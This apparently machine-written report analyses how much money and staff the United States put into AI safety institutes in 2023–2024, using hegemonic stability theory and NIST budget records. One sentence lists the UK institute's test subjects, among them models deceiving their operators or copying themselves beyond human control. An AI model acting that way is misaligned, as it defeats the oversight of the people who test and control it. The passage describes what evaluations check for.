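# Money and staff the United States put into international AI safety leadership, 2023–2024

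## The institutes, the American claim to lead, and how public money is counted

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in the autumn of 2023. By November 2024, nine countries and the European Union belonged to an International Network of such institutes. In the year between, American officials described their country as a leader of international work on AI safety. Budgets are one way to check that claim, because tests, meetings and experts on loan all cost money.

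### What the institutes do

*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, divides the work of AI safety institutes into research, testing and guidance. Research means finding out how models behave and how to measure their dangers. Testing applies those measures to particular models, before or after release, and guidance turns the results into methods that companies and other governments can use. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, told CSIS that each of these activities should inform the others. It is unusual for one government body to do all three at once, and CSIS attributed the combination to the speed of AI development and the number of open research questions.

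British plans describe most clearly what a test covers. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four early subjects: whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or acquire a weapon; what harm it might do to society, for instance through bias or manipulation; how easily an attacker could get around its safeguards; and whether it had abilities, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself, that could put it beyond human control. The institute would not certify any model as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

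The American institute focused more on guidance. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), it would write guidelines, benchmarks and best practices, run its own evaluations, and prepare technical advice for regulators on matters such as watermarking AI-generated content. This work suited its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department and has a long history of developing standards.

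Governments wanted AI safety institutes in 2023 because ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had surprised them, and they had few people who could judge what the next model might do. The UK government also argued that most tests of the strongest models took place inside the companies that built them, with no common standard of quality, and that outsiders could not verify the results. It added that some tests touch on national security and need secret knowledge that only a state holds. Ministers also expected the UK institute to make Britain a hub for safety research and to speed up the adoption of AI there. A government that funds an institute therefore does so partly for its own benefit, even when it shares the findings with everybody.

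The bodies that followed differ enough that their budgets are hard to compare. According to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, the EU's member of the Network, the AI Office, also enforces the EU's AI law, which no other member does, and Singapore gave the role to a research centre it had set up in 2022. The AI Office's budget may therefore include money for enforcing that law, and Singapore's may include spending on work that predates the idea of an AI safety institute.

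### From a British taskforce to a network of ten

Britain moved first, in April 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary announced what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million in initial funding ("frontier" means the most capable models of the day). On 26 October, Sunak announced that the country would have a permanent AI Safety Institute, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter from Technology Secretary Donelan to a House of Lords committee.

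On 30 October President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which gave the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, 270 days to produce guidelines for safe AI and start work on ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities. In London on 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US institute. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), NIST would run the institute, which would support the tasks in Biden's order.

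Harris was in Britain for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, where governments and companies discussed testing new models. Governments there planned to work toward shared testing methods, explore staff exchanges, and share results with other countries where a model would be used. The UK government offered its institute as its contribution. The taskforce formally became the UK institute on the second day.

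The United States first cooperated with partners bilaterally. In April 2024 it signed a memorandum with the United Kingdom on joint work between their institutes, and it opened a dialogue with the EU AI Office. The wider group dates from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where governments signed the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the International Network on the basis of that statement. The U.S. Department of Commerce described its role more modestly in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, writing that the department and the institute would "help launch" the group and crediting South Korea and other partners with the groundwork. The department also promised to bring the institutes together near San Francisco, where the US institute had just set up a presence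 to recruit staff.

Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul Statement, but neither was on the list of members in September, when Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken named Kenya as the final member for the time being. Kenya joined the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and Australia. Commerce and the State Department would host the first meeting together, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Inaugural Convening of International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, and the members met in San Francisco in November 2024. The Seoul signatories had listed possible activities, such as coordinating research or developing tests together, but had not set goals or decided how to work together. Shortly before the meeting, CSIS warned that any of these activities would require staff time, capacity and possibly money from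 the partners.

### What Washington claimed to lead

The boldest American claim to lead came at the signing ceremony for the executive order, recorded in *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris* (Biden and Harris, 2023). Harris called America a global leader on AI and said that it could build global consensus "in a way that no other country can". Biden said that foreign leaders kept asking him whether the United States would show the way. An earlier statement from Harris's press secretary, *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (Allen, 2023), had presented Harris's coming trip to London as a way to advance the administration's "global leadership" on AI.

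These phrases come from ceremonies and press offices, and on their own they would be weak evidence. Biden's order went further and came close to defining leadership. It included technical advances, but also pioneering the safeguards that responsible use requires, then building and promoting them with the rest of the world. The White House committed the government to work that needs staff: developing a common framework with allies for managing AI's risks, promoting safety principles among other nations, including competitors, and leading "key global conversations and collaborations".

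In London two days later, Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, added that the administration intended its domestic AI policies to serve as a model for global policy. The White House counted the new institute among the actions that demonstrated American leadership. Commerce was more careful. The headline of its announcement described the institute as leading "efforts on AI safety", which sounds like a claim about the world, but the text referred to the US government's own efforts, and Raimondo's stated aim was for the country to be "a global leader" rather than "the" global leader. By the Seoul summit, she was arguing that societies that uphold human rights should write the rules for AI, and offering to host the bodies that would do the technical work.

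Washington claimed to set the example, gather the allies and shape the methods they would share, but it did not promise in any of these statements to spend more than other governments. The only sum Harris mentioned in her London speech was private money, $200 million that ten foundations had committed to AI work in the public interest. Biden said at the signing that he needed Congress to act, but the laws he described concerned children's data, targeted advertising and privacy, and he did not mention money for testing models.

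British ministers made a rival claim to lead, based on funding. The UK government wrote that, with the £100 million for the taskforce, the country was providing "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". Its announcement *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described Britain as a world leader in the field and its institute as a global hub. In a statement printed with that announcement, Raimondo welcomed the British institute and said that it and its American counterpart would work "in lockstep". Neither government seems to have taken offence at the other's claim.

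Outside observers disagreed about who led. CSIS credited the United States with significant leadership because it had been among the first to create an institute and had started the Network. It urged the United States to keep the lead, since any common practices would mostly affect American companies. The Centre for Future Generations, writing before the US election of November 2024, expected the UK institute to remain the Network's leader because of its early start, funding and success in hiring. It thought the American institute could end up with a smaller role if Congress did not provide steady money. CSIS based its assessment on initiative, while the Centre based its own on capacity and cautioned that it was too early to judge how well any of the institutes worked.

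In January 2025 President Donald Trump's White House treated the order behind the American claim as revoked and directed officials to review everything agencies had done under it. Later that year the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### How the two governments count money

A president can assign work by executive order but cannot fund it that way, because under the US Constitution money leaves the Treasury only when a law appropriates it. Parts of Biden's order reflected this limit. For example, the Energy Department had to carry out its plan for testing AI models only as far as "available appropriations" allowed.

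The yearly cycle starts with the *request*, the budget that the president sends to Congress, normally early in the calendar year. The request is not binding, and because it is prepared so far ahead, it can leave out new bodies. The request for the year in which the US institute began went to Congress in March 2023, before either the institute or the British taskforce existed.

An *authorization* is a law that establishes a body or program, or sets the amount that Congress may later provide for it. It gives the body a legal basis but no money. An agency can create a unit under its existing powers, as Commerce did, but a later secretary can undo that decision. This is why Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others wrote to Congress in October 2024 asking it to authorize the US institute before the end of the year. CSIS reported that they also asked for "the accompanying necessary resources",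 since authorization alone would not have provided them.

The cash comes from an *appropriation*, a law that lets an agency spend a stated sum in a fiscal year. The words "up to" in that law matter most here. Suppose Congress gives an agency $100 million for laboratory research and lets it use up to $10 million of that for a new institute. The agency may then give the institute any amount from nothing to $10 million, and whatever it gives leaves less for the other laboratories. A reader who sees "$10 million for the institute" in a news report could easily mistake this permission for new money.

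*Reprogramming* has a similar effect without a new law. The agency moves money it already has from one use to another, and must first notify the congressional appropriations committees if the amount is above a certain threshold. The institute gets more money, another program gets less, and total spending does not change.

When Congress has not passed its appropriations by the start of the fiscal year, it usually passes a *continuing resolution*, a stopgap law that extends the previous year's funding levels and generally forbids agencies to start new activities. Established programs can operate reasonably well under such a law, but a body that had no money the year before has difficulty. Federal agencies were funded by a continuing resolution on the day Harris announced the US institute.

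Staff figures are also hard to compare, because they may count positions, full-time equivalents or people. A *position* is a job that an organization may fill, and it can stay empty for months. A *full-time equivalent* is one year of full-time work, however many people do it. If an agency fills ten full-time positions halfway through the year, it gains ten employees but five full-time equivalents for that year. A *headcount* includes each part-time employee as one person. The UK's AI Security Institute (its name since February 2025) reports more than 100 technical staff but does not specify which measure it uses. People on loan from other agencies or from companies further complicate comparisons, because their salaries may appear in the lender's accounts.

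The two countries also use different financial years. The US fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2024 began in October 2023. The British financial year runs from 1 April to 31 March and is named for both years it spans. Fiscal 2024 and the British year 2024–25 overlap by only six months.

| Event | US fiscal year | UK financial year |
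|---|---|---|
| British taskforce, April 2023 | 2023 | 2023–24 |
| Bletchley summit and both institutes, November 2023 | 2024 | 2023–24 |
| Seoul summit and launch of the Network, May 2024 | 2024 | 2024–25 |
| San Francisco meeting, November 2024 | 2025 | 2024–25 |

Even specialists blur these distinctions. The Centre for Future Generations lists the US institute's $10 million under "2024/25", a British label that straddles two American fiscal years. The same table gives the UK institute £100 million, "secured until 2030", merging two separate commitments. The £100 million was the initial investment in the taskforce. Ministers separately pledged to repeat the 2024–25 amount every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute showed that it still needed the money. The Centre distinguishes the two elsewhere in its text, but anyone who copied the table would spread the initial sum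 over most of a decade and make British spending look several times smaller than ministers had promised.

A fair comparison therefore needs yearly amounts from matching periods, with new money counted separately from money that an agency took from its other work. Those figures would make it possible to ask whether, in 2023 and 2024, the United States funded the leadership it claimed.

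## What the theory says a leading state should pay

American officials claimed in 2023 to lead on AI safety but did not say how much a leader should spend. Scholars of international relations have debated that question since the 1970s, mostly in relation to trade, money and defence. Their best-known answer is hegemonic stability theory, which holds that a stable world order is most likely when one dominant state, the hegemon, is able and willing to bear much of the cost.

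### Kindleberger's stabilizer

The theory grew out of *The World in Depression* (1973), a study of the Great Depression in which the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the world economy needed "one stabilizer" and did not have one in 1929. A review from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, lists the duties he gave the stabilizing country: to keep its market open to goods that have no other buyer, to lend abroad when other lenders withdraw, and to act as lender of last resort. These duties are most expensive in a crisis, when a government would rather look after itself. Kindleberger thought Britain, which had done the job before the First World War, was no longer able to do it and the United States was unwilling.

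Kindleberger treated ability and willingness as separate conditions. An essay on his book in *Perspectives from Around the World*, a series from the Japanese research institute RIETI, describes the missing hegemon as a power "able and willing" to take smaller countries' interests into account. Kindleberger claimed that order would suffer if nobody paid, but he left open whether the richest state would pay. His theory is therefore consistent with a rich country declining to pay, as the United States did around 1930.

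By 1981 Kindleberger was describing the stabilizer's work as supplying public goods. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers* (Hausken and Plümper, 1996) lists his examples, including open trade, stable exchange rates and common standards of measurement. Of these, common standards come closest to what AI safety institutes produce. A published method for testing models would help even a government that had spent nothing on it, so governments have a reason to free ride by leaving the cost to others.

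Kindleberger preferred the word "leadership" to "hegemony", which he thought suggested force, and compared the leader to the father of a family. The economist Hamada (1995), in *A Simple Analytic of a Selfish Hegemon*, found this comparison strange because he saw no reason for a nation of self-interested people to behave altruistically. He preferred an explanation in which the leader pays out of self-interest.

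### Why the largest beneficiary pays

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that members of a large group usually will not pay for a shared good voluntarily, because each would bear the full cost of a contribution and receive a tiny part of the benefit. A small group with unequal members is more likely to provide the good, because one member may gain so much that buying it is worthwhile even if nobody else helps. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged".

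Hamada illustrates the idea with a manor. A lord who owns most of the land will build roads and irrigation because his own fields get most of the benefit. The small farmers around him also use the roads and irrigation, without paying. If his share of the land shrinks, he builds less.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied this reasoning to states. They imagined two states, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, with a common enemy and the same price for defence. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy more. Once they are allied, each benefits from the defence the other buys, so Big Atlantis buys only enough to bring the total to what it would have bought alone. That total is more than Little Atlantis wanted, so Little Atlantis buys nothing.

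In Olson and Zeckhauser's argument, the "larger" country is the one that values the good more. If two allies have the same income, the one more afraid of the enemy pays more. So the theory predicts that the United States would pay the most for AI safety only if it had the most at stake. There is some reason to think it did, because, as CSIS pointed out, common testing practices would mostly affect American companies. But if the British government took the dangers more seriously, Britain could have been the "larger" country.

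A large ally cannot easily bargain its smaller partners into paying more. Carrying out a threat to stop paying would deprive it of something it values more than they do. It also has less to gain from bargaining, because a small country would contribute little even if it gave in completely.

### A model with three countries

Suppose that country *i* gains *v*ᵢ · ln(*G*) from the total amount *G* of a shared good, and pays one unit of money for each unit of its own contribution, *g*ᵢ. Here *v*ᵢ measures how much the country values the good. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each further unit worth less than the one before. When the total is *G*, one more unit is worth *v*ᵢ/*G*. Its government keeps contributing while that value exceeds the cost of 1, and stops when *G* = *v*ᵢ.

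In an example with three countries where *v* = 8, 2 and 1, the leader wants a total of 8 units and the others want totals of 2 and 1. Once the leader has supplied 8 units, another unit would be worth only 2/8 to the second country and 1/8 to the third, so neither contributes. The leader receives 8/11 (73%) of the benefit and pays the entire cost.

The three countries together would do best with *G* at 11, where the value to them of another unit, (8 + 2 + 1)/*G*, equals its cost. The leader stops at 8 because it ignores the value of further units to its partners. The theory therefore predicts that the leader will pay more than its share and that the good will still be underfunded.

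The same numbers show why a threat to withdraw is weak. If the leader gave nothing, the second country would supply 2 units, and the leader's net gain would fall from 8.6 to 5.5.

Even a successful negotiation would leave the leader paying more than 90% of the cost. The three countries could agree to supply 11 units and pay 8, 2 and 1, in proportion to their benefits. The leader would gain, but the second country's net gain would fall from 4.2 to 2.8 and the third's from 2.1 to 1.4, so both would do better to keep free riding. If no country accepts a loss compared with free riding, the leader has to pay between 10.0 and 10.5 of the 11 units.

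This model exaggerates in one respect, because a country that gets a good free has more money left over and may spend some of it on the same good. Hamada allowed for this in a model of two countries with equal incomes per person, whose citizens would ideally give a third of their income to public goods. Even in that model, the smaller country contributes nothing unless it has more than two-fifths of the combined population. For comparison, Britain has about a sixth of the combined British and American population.

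### What Olson and Zeckhauser found in NATO

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their argument on 14 members of NATO, using figures for 1964. If they were right, countries with larger economies should have spent larger percentages of their income on defence. The United States, the largest, spent 9.0% of its gross national product, and Luxembourg, the smallest, spent 1.7%. The rank correlation between the size of a member's economy and its defence percentage was 0.49, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical order. The correlation was statistically significant at the 5% level, and differences in income per person did not explain it. In 1960 the correlation was 0.635.

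The 1964 result depends heavily on individual countries. Without the United States, the correlation among the other 13 falls to 0.36, too weak to pass the same test. Without Portugal, it rises to about 0.73. Portugal was one of the poorest members but had the second-highest defence percentage, and Olson and Zeckhauser mention that its forces were also fighting an independence movement in Angola. That war served only Portugal's purposes, even if the troops added something to NATO's strength.

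Their more persuasive evidence comes from a comparison within the alliance. NATO members paid for their own armed forces but split the cost of shared infrastructure, such as pipelines and supply depots, by negotiated percentages. Under such an arrangement a country that wants one more unit pays only part of its price, and cannot leave the whole cost to a partner. The theory therefore predicts that large countries will overpay for forces but not for infrastructure. Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960 yield these shares of the alliance's totals:

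| Country | National income | Military budgets | Infrastructure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 74% | 37% |
| United Kingdom | 9% | 8% | 10% |
| Germany | 8% | 4% | 14% |
| France | 7% | 6% | 12% |
| Other ten members | 14% | 8% | 28% |

The United States paid a larger share of the cost of forces than its share of income, and a much smaller share of the cost of infrastructure. Across all 14 members, the correlation between national income and the percentage of it spent on infrastructure was −0.538. Cost-sharing was probably not the only cause. European governments had their own reasons to pay, because the facilities stood in continental Europe, brought in foreign currency and eventually became the host countries' property.

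Evidence from outside NATO was mixed. Among 97 United Nations members, larger economies came closer to paying their assessed contributions in full, or exceeded them. In one set of foreign aid data, a donor's size was strongly related to its generosity, but in another the relation fell just short of statistical significance.

Olson and Zeckhauser also described cases in which small countries do not limit their contributions. In all-out war, a country may keep up its own effort however much its allies add, as Britain did while the United States mobilized between 1941 and 1944. A government will also pay for benefits it can keep, such as the research hub that British ministers hoped to gain from their institute.

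Hildebrandt (1990), in *Measuring the Burden of Alliance Activities*, proposed a measure that deals with this problem. He counted only the part of a country's contribution that spills over to its allies, then divided it by the country's income plus the spillovers it receives from them. This measure is fairer in principle, but it requires estimating how much of each contribution spills over. For bodies as new as the AI safety institutes, any estimate would be close to a guess.

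### Leaders who profit, and groups that need no leader

Critics have disputed nearly every step of the argument from Kindleberger's stabilizer to Olson's large state that pays a disproportionate share. In *Choosing How to Cooperate*, Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) called the theory "rather thoroughly discredited", citing thin evidence and weak foundations, although they still thought the distribution of power mattered. The rival accounts are useful here because they give different predictions about who pays.

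The political scientist Robert Gilpin argued that a dominant state builds international order to serve its own power and wealth. *Hegemonic Stability Theory* (Webb and Krasner, 1989) notes that Gilpin accepted the public goods argument but put more weight on how economic ties affect national power. In his account, the dominant state writes the rules and can make weaker states help pay for them. In AI safety, such a state might set the test methods at home and expect its allies to provide the staff and money to apply them.

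John Conybeare questioned whether free trade, the theory's main example, was a public good. A government can shut out a particular country's exports with tariffs or quotas, and a large country can use its market power to get better terms from small ones. In that case the strong exploit the weak, the reverse of Olson's model. Joanne Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (1989), replied that such critics had overstated their case. A dominant state that expects to trade with the same partners for decades has a reputation to protect, which may restrain it from exploiting them. And although governments can exclude countries that do not cooperate, somebody must pay to monitor and punish them, and that enforcement is itself a public good. Gowa also criticized the theory for neglecting the politics of trade between states that have no government above them.

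Some benefits of an AI safety institute are also excludable. Anyone can use a published test method, but an institute can restrict classified findings about weapons, or early access to a company's model, to itself and a few partners. Olson's reasoning therefore applies well to published methods but poorly to these restricted benefits.

Duncan Snidal argued in 1985 that a few middling states could supply a public good together, and that a dominant power's decline might improve the result. The three-country model shows how this could happen if the total value stays at 11 but is divided more evenly, so that *v* = 4, 4 and 3. Without an agreement, the countries supply only 4 units. If they supply 11 and pay 4, 4 and 3, each does slightly better than it would by free riding on those 4 units. With values of 8, 2 and 1, the same kind of deal made the two smaller countries worse off. A more equal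 division makes a deal attractive to every country, though each government would still be tempted to sign and then not pay.

Hausken and Plümper added that when several groups of countries could provide the good, each country prefers a group that excludes it, and they may fail to agree on who will pay. Stone and colleagues modelled states that meet repeatedly. In their model, a very large leader gathers a narrow coalition whose members contribute heavily. As the leader weakens, participation generally rises, but each member contributes less.

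Robert Keohane accepted in *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982) that relatively large actors have greater incentives to provide collective goods. But he argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions can sustain cooperation after the dominant state has declined, because they make it easier to reach agreements and to see who is breaking them. On this view, a leader's main contribution may be to set up the institution, after which the yearly costs can be modest and shared among members.

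Carla Norrlof argued in *America's Global Advantage* (2010) that the United States gains more from its leading position than it spends on maintaining it, partly because the world uses the dollar. If she is right, a large American budget would not prove generosity. Budgets alone could not refute her argument, because they leave out what the leading state gets back.

### Goods that depend on the best single effort

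Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that contributions add up, as soldiers in an alliance roughly do. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1983 that some public goods work differently. A sea wall around an island protects everybody only as well as its lowest section, so the smallest effort determines the result. When several batteries fire at a single incoming missile, one hit is enough. Hirshleifer called goods of this second kind "best-shot" goods.

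The best method for testing AI models may provide most of the benefit. If one institute develops and publishes a reliable way to find out whether a model would help somebody build a weapon, nine weaker methods add little. Additional teams still have some value, because nobody knows beforehand which team will succeed, and a second team can catch the first one's mistakes. In other tasks, each institute's work adds to the total. For example, an institute that tests models in its own languages covers languages that the others have not.

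For best-shot goods, the total in the three-country model is the largest single contribution. With values of 8, 2 and 1, the leader still supplies 8 units and the others supply nothing. If the second country's value is instead 3 and it moves first, it supplies 3 units. Adding 5 more would not bring the total to 8, so the leader would have to pay for all 8 units itself, for a net gain of 8.6. It gains more, 8.8, by supplying nothing and using its ally's 3 units, so it free rides on the smaller country.

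When contributions add up, the leader would pay the missing 5 units even if an ally had contributed first. The difference matters for AI safety because Britain committed its money first. A low American budget could mean that the United States was unwilling to lead, or that it saw little point in paying for work Britain was already doing well.

### Four predictions to test

Taken together, Kindleberger and Olson imply four things about the money behind AI safety, provided that the United States had the most at stake.

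The theory predicts that the United States spent the largest sum. This is a weak test, because the US economy is so much bigger than its partners' that it could spend the most while spending a smaller share of its economy than any of them. Finding that it did not spend the most would therefore be stronger evidence against the theory than the opposite finding would be for it. Snidal would not make this prediction, because if several mid-sized states supply the good together, the United States need not be one of them, and any country could have the largest budget. For best-shot goods, the largest spender could be whichever capable country committed first.

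The American share of the cost should also have been greater than the American share of income. This prediction is the closest to the NATO study, and a burden ratio can test it: a country's yearly public spending on its institute per million dollars of GDP. The American ratio should be higher than that of the other members taken together. Gilpin's account implies the opposite, since a leader that can make others pay should carry less than its share. A high American ratio would not contradict Norrlof, who would ask what Washington received in return.

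A leader should fill funding gaps that others leave. The United States should pay if partners cannot afford to attend a meeting or nobody has budgeted for a joint test, and add money when another member falls short. Keohane would expect agreed rules to fill many of these gaps by dividing costs in advance, with no single government acting as the payer of last resort. The relevant evidence is in travel budgets, staff time and hosting costs as well as the institutes' main budgets.

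Finally, the theory predicts that smaller states will hold back, with lower burden ratios than the United States and less reason to add money as American spending grows. Snidal and Keohane, however, would expect smaller states to pay their share if they believe others will too, and Gilpin would expect them to pay under pressure. High spending by a small country needs careful interpretation, because a government that wants a research hub or an early look at new models may pay for it whatever the United States does.

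## What Congress was asked for and what it gave

The US institute started without a budget of its own. For fiscal 2024 Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on it, and NIST took the money from its existing laboratories. The Biden administration then asked for another $47.7 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2025, with the institute as the most prominent item. Congress never granted it, and the $10 million ceiling stayed in place for a second year.

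### Four senators ask for $10 million

Harris announced the institute a month into fiscal 2024, too late to be in the president's budget request for that year, so Congress had to add the money. On 5 January 2024, two Republican senators, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, and two Democrats, Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell, wrote to the leaders of the Senate subcommittee that drafts the Commerce Department's budget. They asked for $10 million to establish the institute (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024).

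NIST probably supplied the figure, or at least agreed to it, because the senators explained what they understood the agency would do with the money. NIST would hire experts in model evaluation and red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It would also speed up its work on testing environments, help form a joint research center on evaluation methods, and support the institute's consortium of companies and other outside organizations.

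The senators also made an international argument. They described the institute as a "cost-effective strategy" for keeping the American lead in AI innovation and as a sign that the country wanted to work with other governments. But none of the uses they listed for the $10 million was specifically international. The money would pay for a domestic testing program, and any diplomatic benefit would come from having that program.

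Congress passed the fiscal 2024 act in March. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer said in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* that NIST would receive "up to $10 million", which he called a down payment. The four senators welcomed "$10 million in initial funding", without the "up to", in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Neither announcement gave the source of the money.

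### Where NIST found the money

Three months later, in a set of slides titled *NIST Budget Update*, the acting director of NIST's Program Coordination Office explained that the agency would reprogram up to $10 million from its research budget to launch the institute (Szakal, 2024). Congress had just cut that budget from $890 million to $857 million. If NIST used the full $10 million, its other laboratory work would be left with about $847 million, nearly 5% less than the year before, without counting inflation.

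Szakal listed 16 areas that NIST would keep at their fiscal 2023 levels, in line with the act and its explanatory statements. They ranged from quantum science and cybersecurity to research on pyrrhotite, a mineral that can make concrete foundations crumble. So the cut and the institute's $10 million had to come mostly from other areas.

Axios reported that NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told a congressional hearing in May 2024 that the year's cuts had led to a hiring freeze and to the departure of students and postdoctoral researchers who worked on standards for electric vehicles, clinical measurement and biology. NIST was setting up the AI Safety Institute while these researchers were leaving. The institute was not the main cause of the losses, since Congress had cut the laboratories' funding by more than three times the amount NIST moved to the institute.

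The account that pays for the laboratories grew in the same year, from $953 million to $1,080 million. The growth went to local projects, often called earmarks, which rose from $62.5 million to $222.8 million. Members of Congress direct this money to particular recipients, usually in their own states or districts, so NIST passes it on and cannot use it for its own research. The $160 million increase in earmarks was 16 times the most that NIST could spend on the institute.

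Congress cut both home-district projects and NIST's own programs in the same year. It put more of the remaining local projects in the research account but cut those in the construction account from $332.3 million to $80.2 million, so the total for local projects across NIST fell from $394.8 million to $303.0 million. This overall drop makes it harder to conclude that lawmakers paid for local projects by cutting the laboratories.

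Lower funding for local projects also accounts for more than half of a budget cut that supporters of the institute have cited. In a letter published by Public Knowledge (2025), a Washington advocacy group, a coalition complained of an overall cut to NIST of more than 10% in fiscal 2024. NIST's total did fall by that much, from $1,627 million to $1,460 million, but its budget for its own programs fell by about 6%.

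### What the $47.7 million would have bought

In March 2024 the administration had its first chance to request money for the institute through the regular budget process. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* requested $47.7 million on top of the $35 million the agency already counted as its base for AI research, standards and testing. The increase would have brought the total to $82.7 million and added 44 positions to the existing 28.

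Those 44 positions came to 33 full-time equivalents in the first year, because NIST expected to lose a quarter of the year's work while it recruited. It wanted 14 computer scientists, 12 information technology specialists, 10 social scientists, four program managers and four administrative staff. Planned salaries ranged from about $75,000 to $164,000.

Staff would have taken only a small part of the money. NIST planned to use the $47.7 million as follows:

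| Planned use | $ million | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 14.0 | 29% |
| Research and development contracts | 13.5 | 28% |
| Salaries and benefits | 5.7 | 12% |
| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | 5.1 | 11% |
| Other services | 4.8 | 10% |
| Equipment, supplies and maintenance | 4.3 | 9% |
| Travel | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| Printing and shipping | 0.1 | 0.3% |

Salaries alone were $4.3 million. More than half of the increase would have gone to grants and research contracts, so comparing the American and British institutes by headcount would leave out most of what NIST wanted to fund. Travel, the smallest line that bears on international work, was $211,000, or about $6,400 for each full-time equivalent, enough for a few trips abroad. NIST wrote that the money would help it lead the efforts of American industry, consumers and "partner nations" on AI safety, but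 it set aside no sum for working with those nations. Some of the grants or contracts might have supported joint projects, though NIST mentioned none in its submission.

NIST attached a single performance measure to the request, the number of benchmarks it would evaluate on newly built AI testbeds. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for measuring a model, and a testbed is the computing setup for running it. NIST expected to evaluate three benchmarks in 2025 and to reach 12 a year by 2029 if it got the money, and to evaluate none in any year if it didn't.

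This was a modest target for such a large increase, and it measured little about safety. It did not count the models NIST would test before release, the dangerous capabilities it would look for, or the methods other governments would adopt. The number of benchmarks was the only measure Congress had of what the United States would get for $47.7 million. NIST's quantum request in the same document had equally thin measures: research papers published, and students and postdoctoral researchers trained.

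### $47.7 million, $50 million or $65 million

The $47.7 million request covered both the institute and NIST's wider AI program. The institute would write guidelines, build tools and evaluate dangerous capabilities. The wider program included research on trustworthiness, testing infrastructure, and help for organizations that use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI. NIST did not divide the money between the two. The institute would have received some of it, perhaps most, but there is no basis for attributing the whole amount to the institute.

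Two rounder figures also circulate: $50 million for the institute and $65 million for the Commerce Department. The $50 million is probably $47.7 million rounded up, with the wider program's money attributed to the institute. The $65 million is for the whole department, of which NIST is one agency. If it includes NIST's request, as seems likely, about $17 million was for other AI work in the department. Adding any of these figures together would count the same money twice.

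NIST requested $82.7 million for its AI program as a whole, including the base of $35 million it already had. It calculated that base from the stopgap law in force when it prepared the request, before Congress had allowed anything for the institute. The $35 million was therefore not the institute's budget, and the $10 million Congress later allowed for the institute was not an addition to NIST's funds.

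The safest description of the administration's request, for comparison with other countries, is up to $47.7 million in new money for an AI program that included the institute.

### The House and Senate committees

Locascio told Congress in May 2024 that NIST was on track to meet its deadlines under Biden's executive order, but that it would be "very, very tough moving forward" without additional funding for the institute. Axios reported that House Republicans were then planning a 6% cut to NIST.

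In July, the House Appropriations Committee approved a seemingly milder bill, which gave NIST $1.415 billion, 3% less than the year before, according to the committee's summary. The bill put $28 million more into the research account than the administration had requested, but $245.7 million of that account was for local projects, for which the administration had requested nothing. That left about $757 million for the laboratories, nearly 12% less than in fiscal 2024.

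| NIST's research account, $ million | Laboratories | Local projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023, enacted | 890.5 | 62.5 | 953.0 |
| Fiscal 2024, enacted | 857.2 | 222.8 | 1,080.0 |
| Fiscal 2025, request | 975.0 | 0 | 975.0 |
| Fiscal 2025, House committee | 757.3 | 245.7 | 1,003.0 |
| Fiscal 2025, Senate committee | about 970 | about 95 | 1,064 |

The Senate split is an estimate. The Computing Research Association's *FY25 Appropriations Update* (2024) put the Senate committee's increase at just over 13% excluding local projects, although the account's total was slightly lower than in fiscal 2024. The American Institute of Physics' budget tracker, *FY2025 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2025), normally excludes such projects from its figures for the same reason.

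The House Appropriations Committee did not name the institute in its report's section on NIST research. It supported AI research "within NIST's core mission objectives" and cited as authority laws from 2021 and 2022, which predate the institute. It also encouraged NIST to keep evaluating and red-teaming AI for biosecurity risks, and to develop tools against the misuse of AI in making genetic material. The committee therefore wanted some of the same work done, but it specified no sum for it and did not indicate that the institute should do it.

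On a generous reading, another part of the committee's report might cover the request. It allowed "up to the request" for research in critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI. But NIST would have had to take the money from a laboratory budget about $100 million smaller than the year before.

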